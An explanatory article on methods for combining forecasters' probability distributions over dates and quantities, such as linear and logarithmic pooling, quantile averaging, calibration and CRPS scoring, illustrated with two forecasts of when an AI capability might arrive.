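# Aggregating probability distributions over dates and quantities

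## Forecasts as distributions and what it means to combine them

Aggregating probability distributions means combining several forecasts of one unknown quantity, each a distribution over its possible values, into a single distribution. Weather services do this with the output of different atmospheric models, epidemiologists with rival projections of hospital admissions, and economists with surveys of expected inflation. The same problem comes up when several people predict the year an AI capability will arrive. The practice began with single numbers, and *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces it back at least to Francis Galton, who found in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was remarkably close to the real weight. Combining whole distributions came much later and raises questions that averaging single guesses does not.

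Suppose two forecasters, A and B, each give a distribution for the date at which a certain AI capability arrives. Both distributions are normal (bell curves). A's has a mean of 2032 and a standard deviation of 3 years, and B's has a mean of 2045 and a standard deviation of 5 years. A reader planning around the date wants one distribution, but the forecasters disagree by far more than either allows for. B puts the chance of arrival by 2032 at about 1 in 200, and A puts the chance of arrival after 2045 at less than 1 in 100,000.

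### Reading a distribution

The cumulative distribution function, or CDF, gives the probability that the event has happened by each date. It rises from 0 towards 1 over time. At the start of 2035, A's CDF is 84% and B's is 2%. The density is the slope of the CDF, or how fast probability accumulates around a date. A's density peaks at about 13% per year, while B's is more spread out and peaks at about 8% per year. The quantile function is the inverse of the CDF. It takes a probability and returns the date at which the CDF reaches it, so the 10% quantile is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the event has happened.

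The 50% quantile is the median. The mean is the average of all possible dates, each weighted by its probability. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

| | 10% quantile | 50% quantile (median) | 90% quantile | Mean | Variance (years²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028.2 | 2032.0 | 2035.8 | 2032 | 9 |
| B | 2038.6 | 2045.0 | 2051.4 | 2045 | 25 |

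This report treats dates as points on a continuous scale, so 2028.2 falls early in 2028. The mean and median of a normal distribution are equal, but many forecasts of arrival dates have a long late tail, which makes the mean later than the median. A headline year from such a forecast could be either one. Forecasters seldom give a complete curve. They usually answer a few questions, and an analyst fits the rest of the curve.

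### Two directions of averaging

If we draw both CDFs on one graph, with years on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical axis, A's curve rises first and B's lies some distance to its right. There are two obvious ways to find a curve between them.

One is to pick a year and average the heights. At 2040, A's curve stands at 99.6% and B's at 15.9%, so the average is 57.7%. Repeating this at every year gives the linear pool. The other is to pick a height and average the years. At a probability of 10%, A's curve has reached 2028.2 and B's 2038.6, which average to 2033.4. Repeating this at every probability gives the quantile average. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, call the two directions vertical and horizontal. With equal weights, and writing F for a CDF and F⁻¹ for its quantile function, the formulas are:

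Vertical: F(x) = ½ [F_A(x) + F_B(x)], for each year x

Horizontal: F⁻¹(p) = ½ [F_A⁻¹(p) + F_B⁻¹(p)], for each probability p

Horizontal and vertical averaging give different curves, even with the same two forecasts and the same equal weights. At 2033.4, the horizontal average is 10%, by construction, while the vertical average is 34%. The estimated probability of an early arrival is therefore more than three times as high with the vertical average.

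Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) compare the shapes of the two averages in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, using another pair of normal distributions, one with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, the other with mean 120 and standard deviation 5. The horizontal average is a single bell curve with mean 110 and standard deviation 7.5. The vertical average also has mean 110, but its density has two humps, one over each forecast. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026) use the same pair in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*. They interpret a vertical average as treating the forecasts as alternative accounts of the future, one of which may be the true one, and a horizontal average as treating them as uncertain estimates of a single true distribution.

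If A and B had each given only a probability of arrival by 2040, there would be no second axis to average along. An analyst would still have to choose a kind of mean (of the probabilities, say, or of the odds), and a large literature deals with that choice. That literature does not settle how to combine curves, because applying the favoured rule for single probabilities at every year assumes that the curves should be averaged vertically. The name of a rule also does not always identify one curve. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, point out that a linear formula keeps its form whether applied to CDFs or to densities, while a nonlinear formula changes. An analyst who averages the logarithms of densities will therefore get a different distribution from one who averages the log odds of CDFs, though both might describe their method as averaging on a log scale.

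According to Gneiting and Ranjan, the best procedure in theory would pool the evidence behind the forecasts rather than average them, and issue the distribution that someone would hold who knew everything known to either A or B. That is rarely possible, because forecasters report their distributions but not all the data, theories and hunches behind them. The most one can realistically aim for is the distribution of the outcome given the stated forecasts. Even that requires knowing how outcomes have tended to relate to such forecasts, and a pooling rule is a formula used in place of this knowledge.

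### Calibration and dispersion

The stand-in's quality depends on how its distributions compare with what happens. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) sets out a way to judge this that meteorologists and epidemiologists still use. Its first notion is calibration, meaning that outcomes occur as often as the forecaster's stated probabilities imply. Across many questions, about a tenth of the events should arrive before the forecaster's 10% quantile, about half before the median, and so on at every level.

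The standard check uses the probability integral transform, or PIT, which is the value of the forecast's CDF at the outcome. If the capability arrives at the start of 2035, A's PIT value is 0.84 and B's is 0.02. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, since an outcome is as likely to land in the first tenth of the forecaster's probability as in any other tenth, so a histogram of the values should be flat. The histogram has a hump around 0.5 when the distributions are too wide, because too many outcomes fall near their middle, and a U shape when they are too narrow, because too many fall in the tails. A slope from one side to the other means the forecasts are biased, such as dates that are always too early.

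Gneiting and Ranjan define dispersion by the variance of a forecast's PIT values, which is 1/12 when the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They call a forecast overdispersed if the variance is smaller than 1/12 and underdispersed if it is larger. In their example, the outcome is a known number plus a standard normal error, and the forecaster gives a normal distribution centred on the known number. The PIT histogram is flat when the forecast's standard deviation is 1, U-shaped when it is 0.75 and hump-shaped when it is 1.25.

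Dispersion in this sense differs from width. B's distribution is wider than A's, but a reader can't tell from the two curves whether B's is too wide or A's too narrow. Judging that requires many outcomes. One arrival date yields one PIT value, and Howerton and colleagues note that a single observation makes it hard to discern whether a distribution is calibrated. For a capability that arrives once, the evidence about A and B has to come from their record on other questions, if they have one.

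### Sharpness and the CRPS

A flat histogram is necessary but far from sufficient for a good forecaster. Gneiting and colleagues ran a simulation of 10,000 rounds in which four different forecasters all produced essentially flat histograms. Each round, they drew a number from a standard normal distribution, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with that number as its mean and a variance of 1. The ideal forecaster knew the number and gave the right distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignored the number and always gave the long-run distribution of outcomes. An "unfocused" forecaster gave an equal mixture of the right distribution and a copy shifted up or down by one. The last forecaster assigned each task at random to one of three students. One student aimed too high, another aimed too low, and the third gave too wide a spread.

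The four forecasters differed in sharpness, which is how narrow a distribution is, regardless of the outcome. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals averaged 3.29 units wide, the climatological forecaster's 4.65, and the other two forecasters' 3.68 and 3.62. Gneiting and colleagues therefore proposed that forecasters maximize sharpness subject to calibration, an aim that *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) still adopts. The calibration condition matters because anyone can narrow a distribution without learning anything new. A, for example, could claim a standard deviation of one month. Sharpness is worth having when it comes from information, and *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025) states the formal counterpart, that under a strong form of calibration a better-informed forecast is on average at least as sharp as a less-informed one.

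The aim is a working principle rather than a theorem. Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that pursuing it leads to the ideal forecast, but they also constructed forecasts that meet the PIT condition and still have less total variance than the true distributions. A flat PIT histogram with narrow intervals is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that a forecast is ideal.

To rank forecasters one wants a single number that reflects both properties. For dates and quantities the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Write y for the outcome. Someone who had known the date in advance would have given a CDF that stays at 0 until y and then jumps to 1. The CRPS takes the gap between the forecast's CDF and that step, squares it, and adds it up over all dates:

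CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

The term 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 when x is at or after the outcome and 0 before it. Lower is better. An equivalent form is E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|, where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast: the expected miss, less half the expected distance between two draws. The score comes out in years, and for a forecaster who names a single date it reduces to the size of the error. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the derivation in *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) leads to

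CRPS = σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], with z = (y − μ)/σ,

where Φ and φ are the CDF and density of the standard normal distribution. Applied to A and B, it gives the following.

| Arrival at the start of | A's PIT value | B's PIT value | A's CRPS (years) | B's CRPS (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.7 | 10.2 |
| 2035 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 1.8 | 7.3 |
| 2040 | 0.996 | 0.16 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
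| 2045 | above 0.9999 | 0.50 | 11.3 | 1.2 |

A's CRPS is 0.7 when the outcome falls on A's median, and B's is 1.2 when it falls on B's median. A's is lower because its distribution is sharper. When each misses by 13 years, A scores 11.3 and B 10.2. In the simulation of the four forecasters, the ideal one had the best CRPS, 0.56, and the climatological one the worst, 0.78, although their histograms looked alike.

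The CRPS is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the distribution they believe. Other scores are also proper, notably the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the density at the outcome. For a normal forecast, the CRPS grows roughly in proportion to the size of a large miss, while the logarithmic score grows roughly with its square, so A's narrow curve would be penalized much more heavily under the logarithmic score if the capability arrived in 2045. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, stress that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. The result of a contest between pooling rules can therefore depend on which score the organizers choose.

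One can compute the CRPS along either axis of the graph. Vertically, it is the Brier score (the squared error of a yes-or-no probability) for the question "Will it happen by this date?", summed over all dates. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) describes the horizontal version, in which the CRPS aggregates the performance of the forecast's quantiles over all probability levels.

The vertical version is useful for dates because part of the sum can be computed before the event happens. If 2035 begins and the capability has not arrived, A has already accumulated a penalty of about 1.8 years and B almost none. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues, 2025) applies a score of this kind, the integrated Brier score, to forecasts of the first hard freeze of autumn in Norway and nearby regions. Some of the weather-model runs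 end before any freeze, and the paper treats these as censored, meaning that the freeze date is known only to lie beyond the end of the run.

### The rules

The main pooling rules are these. Most of them allow either equal weights or weights that depend on past performance.

- The linear pool takes the weighted average of the forecasters' probabilities at each date.
- The log-odds average of CDFs converts each forecaster's probability p of arrival by a given date into log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), averages those, and turns the result back into a probability.
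- The logarithmic pool multiplies the forecasters' densities together, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the product so that it integrates to 1.
- The quantile average takes the weighted average of the forecasters' dates at each probability level.
- The median rule takes the middle one of the forecasters' probabilities at each date, which under certain conditions, according to *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, gives the same curve as taking the middle date at each probability.
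- Trimming discards the outermost or the innermost values before averaging the rest.
- Angular averaging, Taylor and Meng's proposal, averages the curves along a slanted line between the vertical and the horizontal, at an angle that past data determine.
- Recalibration passes a distribution through a further function, with parameters that an analyst fits to earlier forecasts and outcomes, so as to correct its spread or its bias.

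## Averaging probabilities

The linear pool is the most frequently used pooling method across a wide range of fields, meteorology and economics among them, according to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace it to a 1961 paper by the statistician Mervyn Stone, or even to Laplace. For n forecasters with CDFs F₁ to Fₙ, the formula is

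F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + … + wₙFₙ(x), for each year x

where no weight is negative and the weights sum to 1. With equal weights, A's 84% and B's 2% for arrival by the start of 2035 give a pooled chance of 43%.

### One forecaster is right

The usual justification for averaging probabilities treats the disagreement as uncertainty about whom to believe. In the essay *Average probabilities, not log odds*, Mennen assumes that one expert gives well-calibrated probabilities that take all the available information into account, that the others add nothing useful, and that the reader has no idea which expert is the good one, even after seeing the numbers. If A and B are equally likely to be that expert, the chance of arrival by any date is half of A's chance plus half of B's. This average is the linear pool, and it follows from the ordinary rules of probability. One can draw a date from it by tossing a coin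 to choose a forecaster and then drawing from that forecaster's curve.

In this model, each forecaster's weight is the probability that they are right, and seeing the forecasts can change it. For example, a reader who finds A's standard deviation of 3 years far too confident has a reason to give A less than half the weight. Romeijn's *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling* derives the same formula differently, as a Bayesian update on other people's opinions, in which the weights can reflect how reliably each person's opinion tracks the truth.

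Mennen also describes a case where the model fails. Two experts start from a probability of 50%, collect independent evidence, and each end up at 25%. Each has found evidence of 3:1 against, so the combined odds are 9:1 against and the right answer is 10%, but averaging gives 25%. The linear pool therefore works better for forecasters who interpret much the same evidence differently than for forecasters who each have separate evidence.

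A commenter on the essay raised a different problem. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth person puts it at 1 in 10, the average is about 1 in 100, which makes the tickets look like a bargain. A reply described a case where the outlier is right. Ten people estimate the chance that, within a year, someone will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine guess 1 in 100 million from the length of the sequence, while the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of SARS-CoV-2. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the probabilities can get both right.

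The linear pool preserves the minority view in proportion to its weight. A puts the chance of arrival after 2045 below 1 in 100,000 and B puts it at 50%, so the pool's probability is 25%.

### The shape of the pooled distribution

The pool's mean is the weighted average of the forecasters' means, which is 2038.5 for A and B. To find the variance, start with the average squared date. For a forecaster with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ this is σᵢ² + μᵢ², and for the pool it is the weighted average of those figures. Subtracting the square of the pooled mean μ and rearranging gives

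σ² = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

or, as Howerton and colleagues put it, the mean of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. For A and B the first part is (9 + 25)/2 = 17. Each forecaster's mean lies 6.5 years from the pooled mean, so the second part is 6.5² = 42.25. The total is 59.25, for a standard deviation of 7.7 years, well above either forecaster's own. About 70% of the variance comes from the disagreement. Asking more people does not shrink it, either. A hundred forecasters split evenly between A's curve and B's would produce exactly the same pool as the two of them.

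The pool's 10% quantile is 2029.5, its median 2036.9 and its 90% quantile 2049.2. The early end of that range depends almost entirely on A and the late end on B. B gives almost no probability to arrival by 2029.5, so the pool reaches 10% where A reaches 20%. A is almost certain of arrival by 2049.2, so the pool reaches 90% where B reaches 80%. At the pool's median, A is 95% sure that the capability has already arrived and B is 95% sure that it hasn't. The pool's median is closer to A's median than to B's because A's distribution is narrower. It falls 1.6 of A's standard deviations after A's median and 1.6 of B's standard deviations before B's median.

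The pooled density has two peaks, one of about 6.8% per year near 2032 and one of 4.0% near 2045. Between them it drops to a low of 2.3% around 2038.5, close to the pooled mean. Two equally weighted normal curves with the same standard deviation produce two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. Whether two peaks are desirable depends on why the forecasters disagree.

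### The axiomatic case

One can also argue for the linear pool without assuming anything about who is right, by listing three properties that a pooling rule should have and checking which rules have them.

- Marginalization: pooling whole distributions and then reading off a smaller set of events gives the same answer as reading off those events first and then pooling.
- Zero preservation: if every forecaster gives an event zero probability, so does the pool.
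- The strong setwise function property: the pooled probability of an event depends only on the forecasters' probabilities for that event, through a function that is the same for every event. A weak version, which Dietrich and List call eventwise independence, allows each event its own function.

McConway proved in 1981 that marginalization is equivalent to the weak version. If zero preservation also holds and there are at least three possible outcomes, the rule must be a linear pool. Dietrich and List credit this theorem to McConway and to Aczél and Wagner (1980).

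The argument can be sketched with three outcomes: arrival before 2035, arrival between 2035 and 2045, and arrival later or never. If every forecaster gives the middle period zero probability, then by zero preservation the pool does too. The forecasters and the pool therefore each give "before 2045" the same probability as "before 2035". Under the weak version, this means that the same function must give the pooled probability for both events. Repeating the step with other pairs shows that one function, D, applies to all events, which is the strong property.

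Now write p for the list of the forecasters' probabilities for the first period and q for the list for the second. Pooled probabilities of separate periods have to add up, so

D(p + q) = D(p) + D(q)

for every possible p and q. The only functions that do this while staying between 0 and 1 are weighted sums with no negative weights. The weights sum to 1 because the pool must be certain of whatever every forecaster is certain of.

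The argument breaks down with two outcomes, because the pooled probabilities of yes and no sum to 1 under many rules, including averaging the log odds. Mennen's essay gives an example with three events, exactly one of which will happen. Each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging the log odds separately for each event gives each one 32.5%, so the total is less than 1, while averaging probabilities gives each one a third. A commenter suggested rescaling the results to sum to 1. Mennen objected that the first event would then have a probability of 32.5% if nobody asked about the others and 33.3% if somebody did, which is a failure of marginalization.

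According to *Pooling operators with the marginalization property* (1984), even without zero preservation, marginalization still requires a weighted sum, but the sum may include one additional distribution that does not depend on the forecasts. An analyst could use that distribution to mix in a historical base rate.

These properties mean that the pooled chance of arrival "by 2035" depends only on each forecaster's chance of arrival by 2035. It stays the same if B changes their mind about 2050 versus 2060. Survey organizers also can't change it by adding years to the questionnaire or removing them, an advantage that Dietrich and List describe as invulnerability to agenda manipulation.

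The log-odds average of CDFs shares this advantage only for questions of the form "by year x". For the five years from the start of 2035 to the start of 2040, A gives a probability of 15.5% and B gives 13.6%. The linear pool gives 14.5%, the quantile average 46%, and the log-odds average of CDFs 62%. Only the linear pool gives a probability between those of the two forecasters here. Elkin and Pettigrew call this property boundedness in *Opinion Pooling*.

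Boundedness is disputable, though it looks like common sense. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a doctor who is 97% confident about a drug dose and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident of the same dose. The second opinion should arguably raise the doctor's confidence above 97%. Similarly, if A and B are each partly right, the years between their forecasts could be more likely than either of them thinks.

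The axioms also have drawbacks. A forecaster's weight has to be the same for every event, so an analyst can't trust A about the early years and B about the late ones. Switching from A to B at 2035 would make the pooled CDF fall from 84% to 2%, but a CDF can never decrease. Dietrich and List add that the setwise property is hard to justify for artificial composite events. They see no reason to pool the chance of "snow or wind" without considering what each forecaster thinks about snow and about wind separately.

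Linear pooling can also create correlations that no forecaster believes exist. Suppose A and B each expect a second capability on the same schedule as the first, and both consider the two dates independent. The pooled chance of each arriving by 2035 is 43%, so independence would imply a 19% chance of both. The linear pool gives 35%, the average of A's 71% and B's 0.05%. This correlation is reasonable for someone who thinks that either A or B is right, because the early arrival of one capability would be evidence for A's forecast of the other. Dietrich and List also point out that geometric and multiplicative pooling fail to preserve independence, and they question whether a rule should preserve it when the independence is accidental.

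Overall, they conclude that linear pooling can be justified on procedural grounds, such as fair representation of the forecasters, but not on epistemic grounds. One reason is that linear pooling lacks external Bayesianity, meaning that updating on new evidence before pooling can give a different result from updating afterward.

### A guarantee about scores

There is, however, a simple argument from accuracy in the linear pool's favour. The CRPS adds up squared gaps, and the square of an average gap is never larger than the average of the squared gaps. The pool's CRPS can therefore never be worse than the weighted average of the forecasters' own scores. The exact relation is

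CRPS(pool) = Σ wᵢ CRPS(Fᵢ) − ∫ Σ wᵢ(Fᵢ(x) − F(x))² dx

The last term measures how far the forecasters' curves lie from the pooled curve. It does not depend on the outcome, so for A and B it is 2.1 years no matter when the capability arrives.

| Arrival at the start of | A's CRPS | B's CRPS | Average of the two | Linear pool's CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 0.7 | 10.2 | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| 2035 | 1.8 | 7.3 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
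| 2040 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| 2045 | 11.3 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 4.1 |

The pool beats both forecasters if the capability arrives in 2040, but if it arrives at one forecaster's median date, that forecaster does much better than the pool. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly to readers who can't tell which forecaster is better.

The linear pool has a similar guarantee for the logarithmic score, and also a stronger one. The pooled density is always at least half of each forecaster's density, so the pool's logarithmic penalty exceeds the better forecaster's by at most log 2, or about 0.69. The quantile average's CRPS is also never worse than the forecasters' average CRPS, so the CRPS guarantee is no reason to prefer the linear pool. But the quantile average has no counterpart to the log 2 bound, because it can put very little density where one forecaster put a lot.

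### Pooling calibrated forecasts

The main objection to the linear pool concerns calibration. Hora (2004) showed in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities* that combining well-calibrated distributions linearly can only make calibration worse. Gneiting and Ranjan generalized the result to any number of forecasters. Their Theorem 3.1 implies that if distinct forecasts are each calibrated, every linear pool that gives them all positive weight is overdispersed.

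The proof takes a few lines. The pooled CDF is a weighted average of the forecasters' CDFs at every date, including the date of the outcome, so the pool's PIT value, Z, is the same weighted average of theirs: Z = Σ wᵢZᵢ. Its variance is

var(Z) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ cov(Zᵢ, Zⱼ)

No covariance in this sum can exceed the largest individual variance, so neither can their weighted average, which is the variance of the pool's PIT. Since a smaller PIT variance means more dispersion, the pool is at least as dispersed as the least dispersed forecaster. For calibrated forecasters, every individual variance is 1/12, and the pool's variance equals 1/12 only if their PIT values are perfectly correlated. Each forecaster's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so perfect correlation would make them identical across forecasters. The theorem assumes the forecasts are distinct, so the pool's variance must be below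 1/12.

For two calibrated forecasters with equal weights, the pool's PIT variance is (1 + ρ)/24, where ρ is the correlation between their PIT values. The pool tends to be more underconfident when their information overlaps less. Suppose an arrival date is 2040 plus two independent deviations, each normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 3 years. One forecaster knows the first deviation and the other knows the second, so someone who knew both would know the exact date. Each forecaster gives a normal distribution centred on 2040 plus the deviation they know, with a standard deviation of 3 years, and each is perfectly calibrated. Their PIT values are uncorrelated, so the pool's PIT variance is 1/24, half the value of 1/12 for a calibrated forecast. The pool's central 80% interval contains the outcome 96% of the time.

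Changing the weights does not solve this. If the outcome follows a standard normal distribution and the forecasts are normal with the right mean but variances of 2 and 3, every weighted average of them is too wide. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* likewise finds that an arithmetic mean of different predictions is underconfident and distorts the forecasters' information. The paper argues that the common explanation, that averaging counts shared information too many times, is not entirely accurate.

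The theorem is consistent with Mennen's model, in which the linear pool is exactly right, because the two start from different assumptions. In Mennen's model only one expert has to be calibrated. If each outcome comes from A's curve or B's with equal probability, the pool is calibrated, and the theorem then implies that at least one of the forecasters is underdispersed. The dispute is therefore partly about what forecasters are like. The linear pool is too wide if they are all calibrated and know different things, but the extra width is appropriate if only one of them is right.

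### Forecasts that are too narrow

Defenders of the linear pool reply that real forecasters are rarely calibrated and that their distributions are often too narrow. Hora found, in an example and in data from experts in a large risk study, that an equally weighted average of overconfident experts can be better calibrated than the experts themselves. In data from training exercises, calibration improved rapidly as the number of experts rose from one to five or six, and only modestly after that. Gneiting and Ranjan accept this point and say that the linear pool's tendency to increase dispersion helps explain its success in applications. In the 2011 version of their paper, they also proved that no linear pool with positive weights can be the fully correct combination of distinct ideal forecasts, but they considered this result of limited practical importance because forecasts are hardly ever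 ideal.

Averaging does not always correct overconfidence, though. The width it adds depends on how much the forecasters disagree, and the formula does not adjust that width to match their overconfidence. In the example of the two deviations, the equally weighted pool would have the correct PIT variance of 1/12 only if each forecaster claimed a standard deviation of about 1.2 years when the right figure is 3. If they were less overconfident, the pool would still be too wide. Forecasters who share the same information and the same overconfidence give nearly identical curves, so averaging them adds almost no width.

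If A and B were both calibrated and their errors were independent, the gap between their means would have a standard deviation of √(9 + 25), or 5.8 years, and a gap of 13 years or more would occur on only about one question in 40. At least one of them is probably too confident or mistaken, in which case some of the width that the linear pool adds was missing from their own forecasts.

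## Averaging log odds or log densities

The linear pool gives a 25% chance of arrival after the start of 2045. Averaging on a logarithmic scale cuts this to less than 0.5%, because it gives much more influence to A's near-certainty of an earlier arrival. Two easily confused rules have this effect.

### Two rules with similar names

The logarithmic pool combines densities:

f(x) = c · f₁(x)^w₁ · … · fₙ(x)^wₙ

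The weights sum to 1, and the constant c makes the total probability 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted average of the log densities, plus a constant.

The log-odds average of CDFs works on the probability of arrival by each date:

log[F(x)/(1 − F(x))] = w₁ log[F₁(x)/(1 − F₁(x))] + … + wₙ log[Fₙ(x)/(1 − Fₙ(x))]

Epoch AI, a research organisation, has used log odds in this way to combine models of AI timelines. The rule always gives a valid CDF. Each forecaster's log odds rise from minus infinity to plus infinity as the date gets later, so their weighted sum does too, and converting it back gives a curve that climbs from 0 to 1. Gneiting and Ranjan use the term "generalized linear pool" for any rule that transforms the CDFs with some function, takes a weighted sum, and reverses the transformation. For a function like log odds, whose values cover the whole real line, they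 require nonnegative weights, which don't have to sum to 1, and CDFs that strictly increase over a common range of dates.

The logarithmic pool is not a generalized linear pool, because its probability of arrival by 2035 depends on the forecasters' whole densities and not only on their probabilities for 2035. For a single yes-or-no question, logarithmic pooling is the same as averaging log odds. Averaging the log odds of CDFs is therefore the same as applying the logarithmic pool separately to "Will it happen by this date?" for every date. The logarithmic pool lacks the marginalization property, so this gives a different curve from pooling the densities. For arrival by the start of 2035, the two methods give 26% and 45%.

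| Equal weights | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile | Arrival before 2035 | Arrival after the start of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2029.5 | 2036.9 | 2049.2 | 43% | 25% |
| Logarithmic pool | 2030.8 | 2035.4 | 2040.1 | 45% | 0.4% |
| Log-odds average of CDFs | 2032.9 | 2036.9 | 2040.4 | 26% | 0.3% |

The log-odds average has the same median as the linear pool because, with equal weights, both rules turn A's 95% and B's 5% at that date into 50%. The medians would generally differ with a third forecaster or unequal weights.

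### Why the sharper forecaster has more influence

The logarithm of a normal density is a parabola, and it bends more steeply when the standard deviation is smaller. Averaging parabolas gives another parabola, so the logarithmic pool of A and B is normal, with

1/σ² = Σ wᵢ/σᵢ² and μ = σ² Σ wᵢμᵢ/σᵢ²

A's parabola curves 25/9, or about 2.8, times as sharply as B's. A's log density therefore falls faster than B's as the date moves away from their respective means, so the pooled mean is closer to A's. A has 74% of the influence on the pooled mean despite having half the weight. The pooled distribution has a mean of 2035.4 and a standard deviation of 3.6 years.

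This is sensible if A's distribution is narrow because A knows more, but if A is overconfident, the rule gives A too much weight. Suppose A halved their standard deviation to 1.5 years without learning anything. The logarithmic pool's mean would move to 2033.1 and its standard deviation would fall to 2.0 years, while the linear pool's mean would stay at 2038.5.

The formula for the logarithmic pool's variance contains no term for disagreement. If B's mean were 2075 instead of 2045, the pool would still have a standard deviation of 3.6 years and would be centred on a date that both forecasters consider very unlikely. With normal curves, the log-odds average of CDFs even becomes narrower as the forecasters move apart. Its 10–90% range for A and B is 7.5 years, slightly less than A's own range of 7.7. A gives only a 38% chance to the dates between the average's 10% and 90% quantiles, and B gives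 them 17%. If B's mean were 2058, the average's range would shrink to 4.7 years.

Thin tails cause that narrowing. Logistic curves resemble normal ones but have heavier tails. Their log odds are straight lines, so averaging the log odds gives a curve whose width does not depend on the distance between the means.

A single peak is still attractive if you think A and B are making noisy estimates of the same thing. Log-concave densities, which include normal curves, always have a single peak. Carvalho, Villela and colleagues proved in *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling* (2023) that the logarithmic pool of log-concave densities is always log-concave, and that, under mild conditions, no other pooling rule always preserves this property.

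### Pooling before or after the news

The best-known argument for the logarithmic pool concerns new evidence. Suppose the forecasters agree on how likely some piece of news would be under each possible arrival date. One can update each forecaster's distribution and then pool, or pool first and then update. A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if both orders always give the same answer. Albert Madansky introduced the idea in *Externally Bayesian Groups* (1964) as a requirement that a group's decisions look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian.

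The logarithmic pool passes in one line. Write ℓ(x) for the likelihood of the news if the capability arrives at x. Updating multiplies every density by ℓ(x), apart from rescaling, so the product in the pool gains a factor of

ℓ(x)^w₁ · … · ℓ(x)^wₙ = ℓ(x)^(w₁ + … + wₙ) = ℓ(x)

Updating the pool would have applied this factor. The last step requires the weights to sum to 1, a condition that *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) derives by the same substitution.

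Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved the converse, that under certain regularity conditions only the logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, characterized all externally Bayesian formulas and gave conditions under which they reduce to a geometric average of the densities. According to *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015), if the pooled value at x may depend only on x and the forecasters' values there, an externally Bayesian rule must be a logarithmic pool with weights summing to 1, possibly multiplied by a fixed function of x.

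The simplest evidence about an arrival date is that the event has not happened yet. Suppose the capability has not arrived by the start of 2032, an outcome to which A had given a probability of 50% and B 99.5%. Conditioning the equal-weight linear pool on this outcome shifts the weights to about one third for A and two thirds for B. Conditioning each forecaster's distribution first and then pooling leaves the weights equal.

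| Median after no arrival by the start of 2032 | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2041.7 | 2037.6 |
| Logarithmic pool | 2036.2 | 2036.2 |
| Log-odds average of CDFs | 2037.1 | 2037.6 |

The linear pool's two answers are four years apart. The log-odds average of CDFs also fails, but its two answers are only half a year apart. Genest's theorem applies to densities, or to the two probabilities of a single yes-or-no question, so it does not support averaging log odds along a whole CDF.

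A defender of the linear pool can reply that its shift in weights is correct. If either A or B is right, the absence of an arrival is evidence against A, who gave an arrival a 50% chance. Returning to equal weights ignores that evidence. An analyst who updates the weights along with the curves gets the same answer in either order, so the linear pool fails the test only if the weights must stay fixed.

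The logarithmic pool never shifts influence toward the forecaster who has proved more accurate. Suppose the capability has still not arrived when 2040 begins. B had given this an 84% chance, and A had given it about 1 in 260. The linear pool now relies almost entirely on B and has a median of 2046.0. The logarithmic pool's median is 2041.3, because A's curve still has 74% of the influence.

### Shared evidence and private evidence

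External Bayesianity applies to evidence that every forecaster receives. If only A receives the evidence, A's density gains the factor ℓ(x), but a logarithmic pool of two equally weighted forecasters gains only the square root of ℓ(x), which halves the effect of the evidence on the log scale. Dietrich and List define a separate axiom for this case, individualwise Bayesianity, which requires that updating one forecaster on private evidence and then pooling give the same result as updating the pool on that evidence.

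That axiom leads to multiplicative pooling, which multiplies the densities together, each with a weight of 1. An additional factor can adjust for what the forecasters already had in common. Without it, pooling A's and B's densities gives a normal distribution with the same mean as the logarithmic pool but a standard deviation of 2.6 years, and news that both forecasters receive would count twice. Dietrich and List therefore recommend geometric pooling (their term for logarithmic pooling) when opinions rest on shared information, and multiplicative pooling when they rest on private information.

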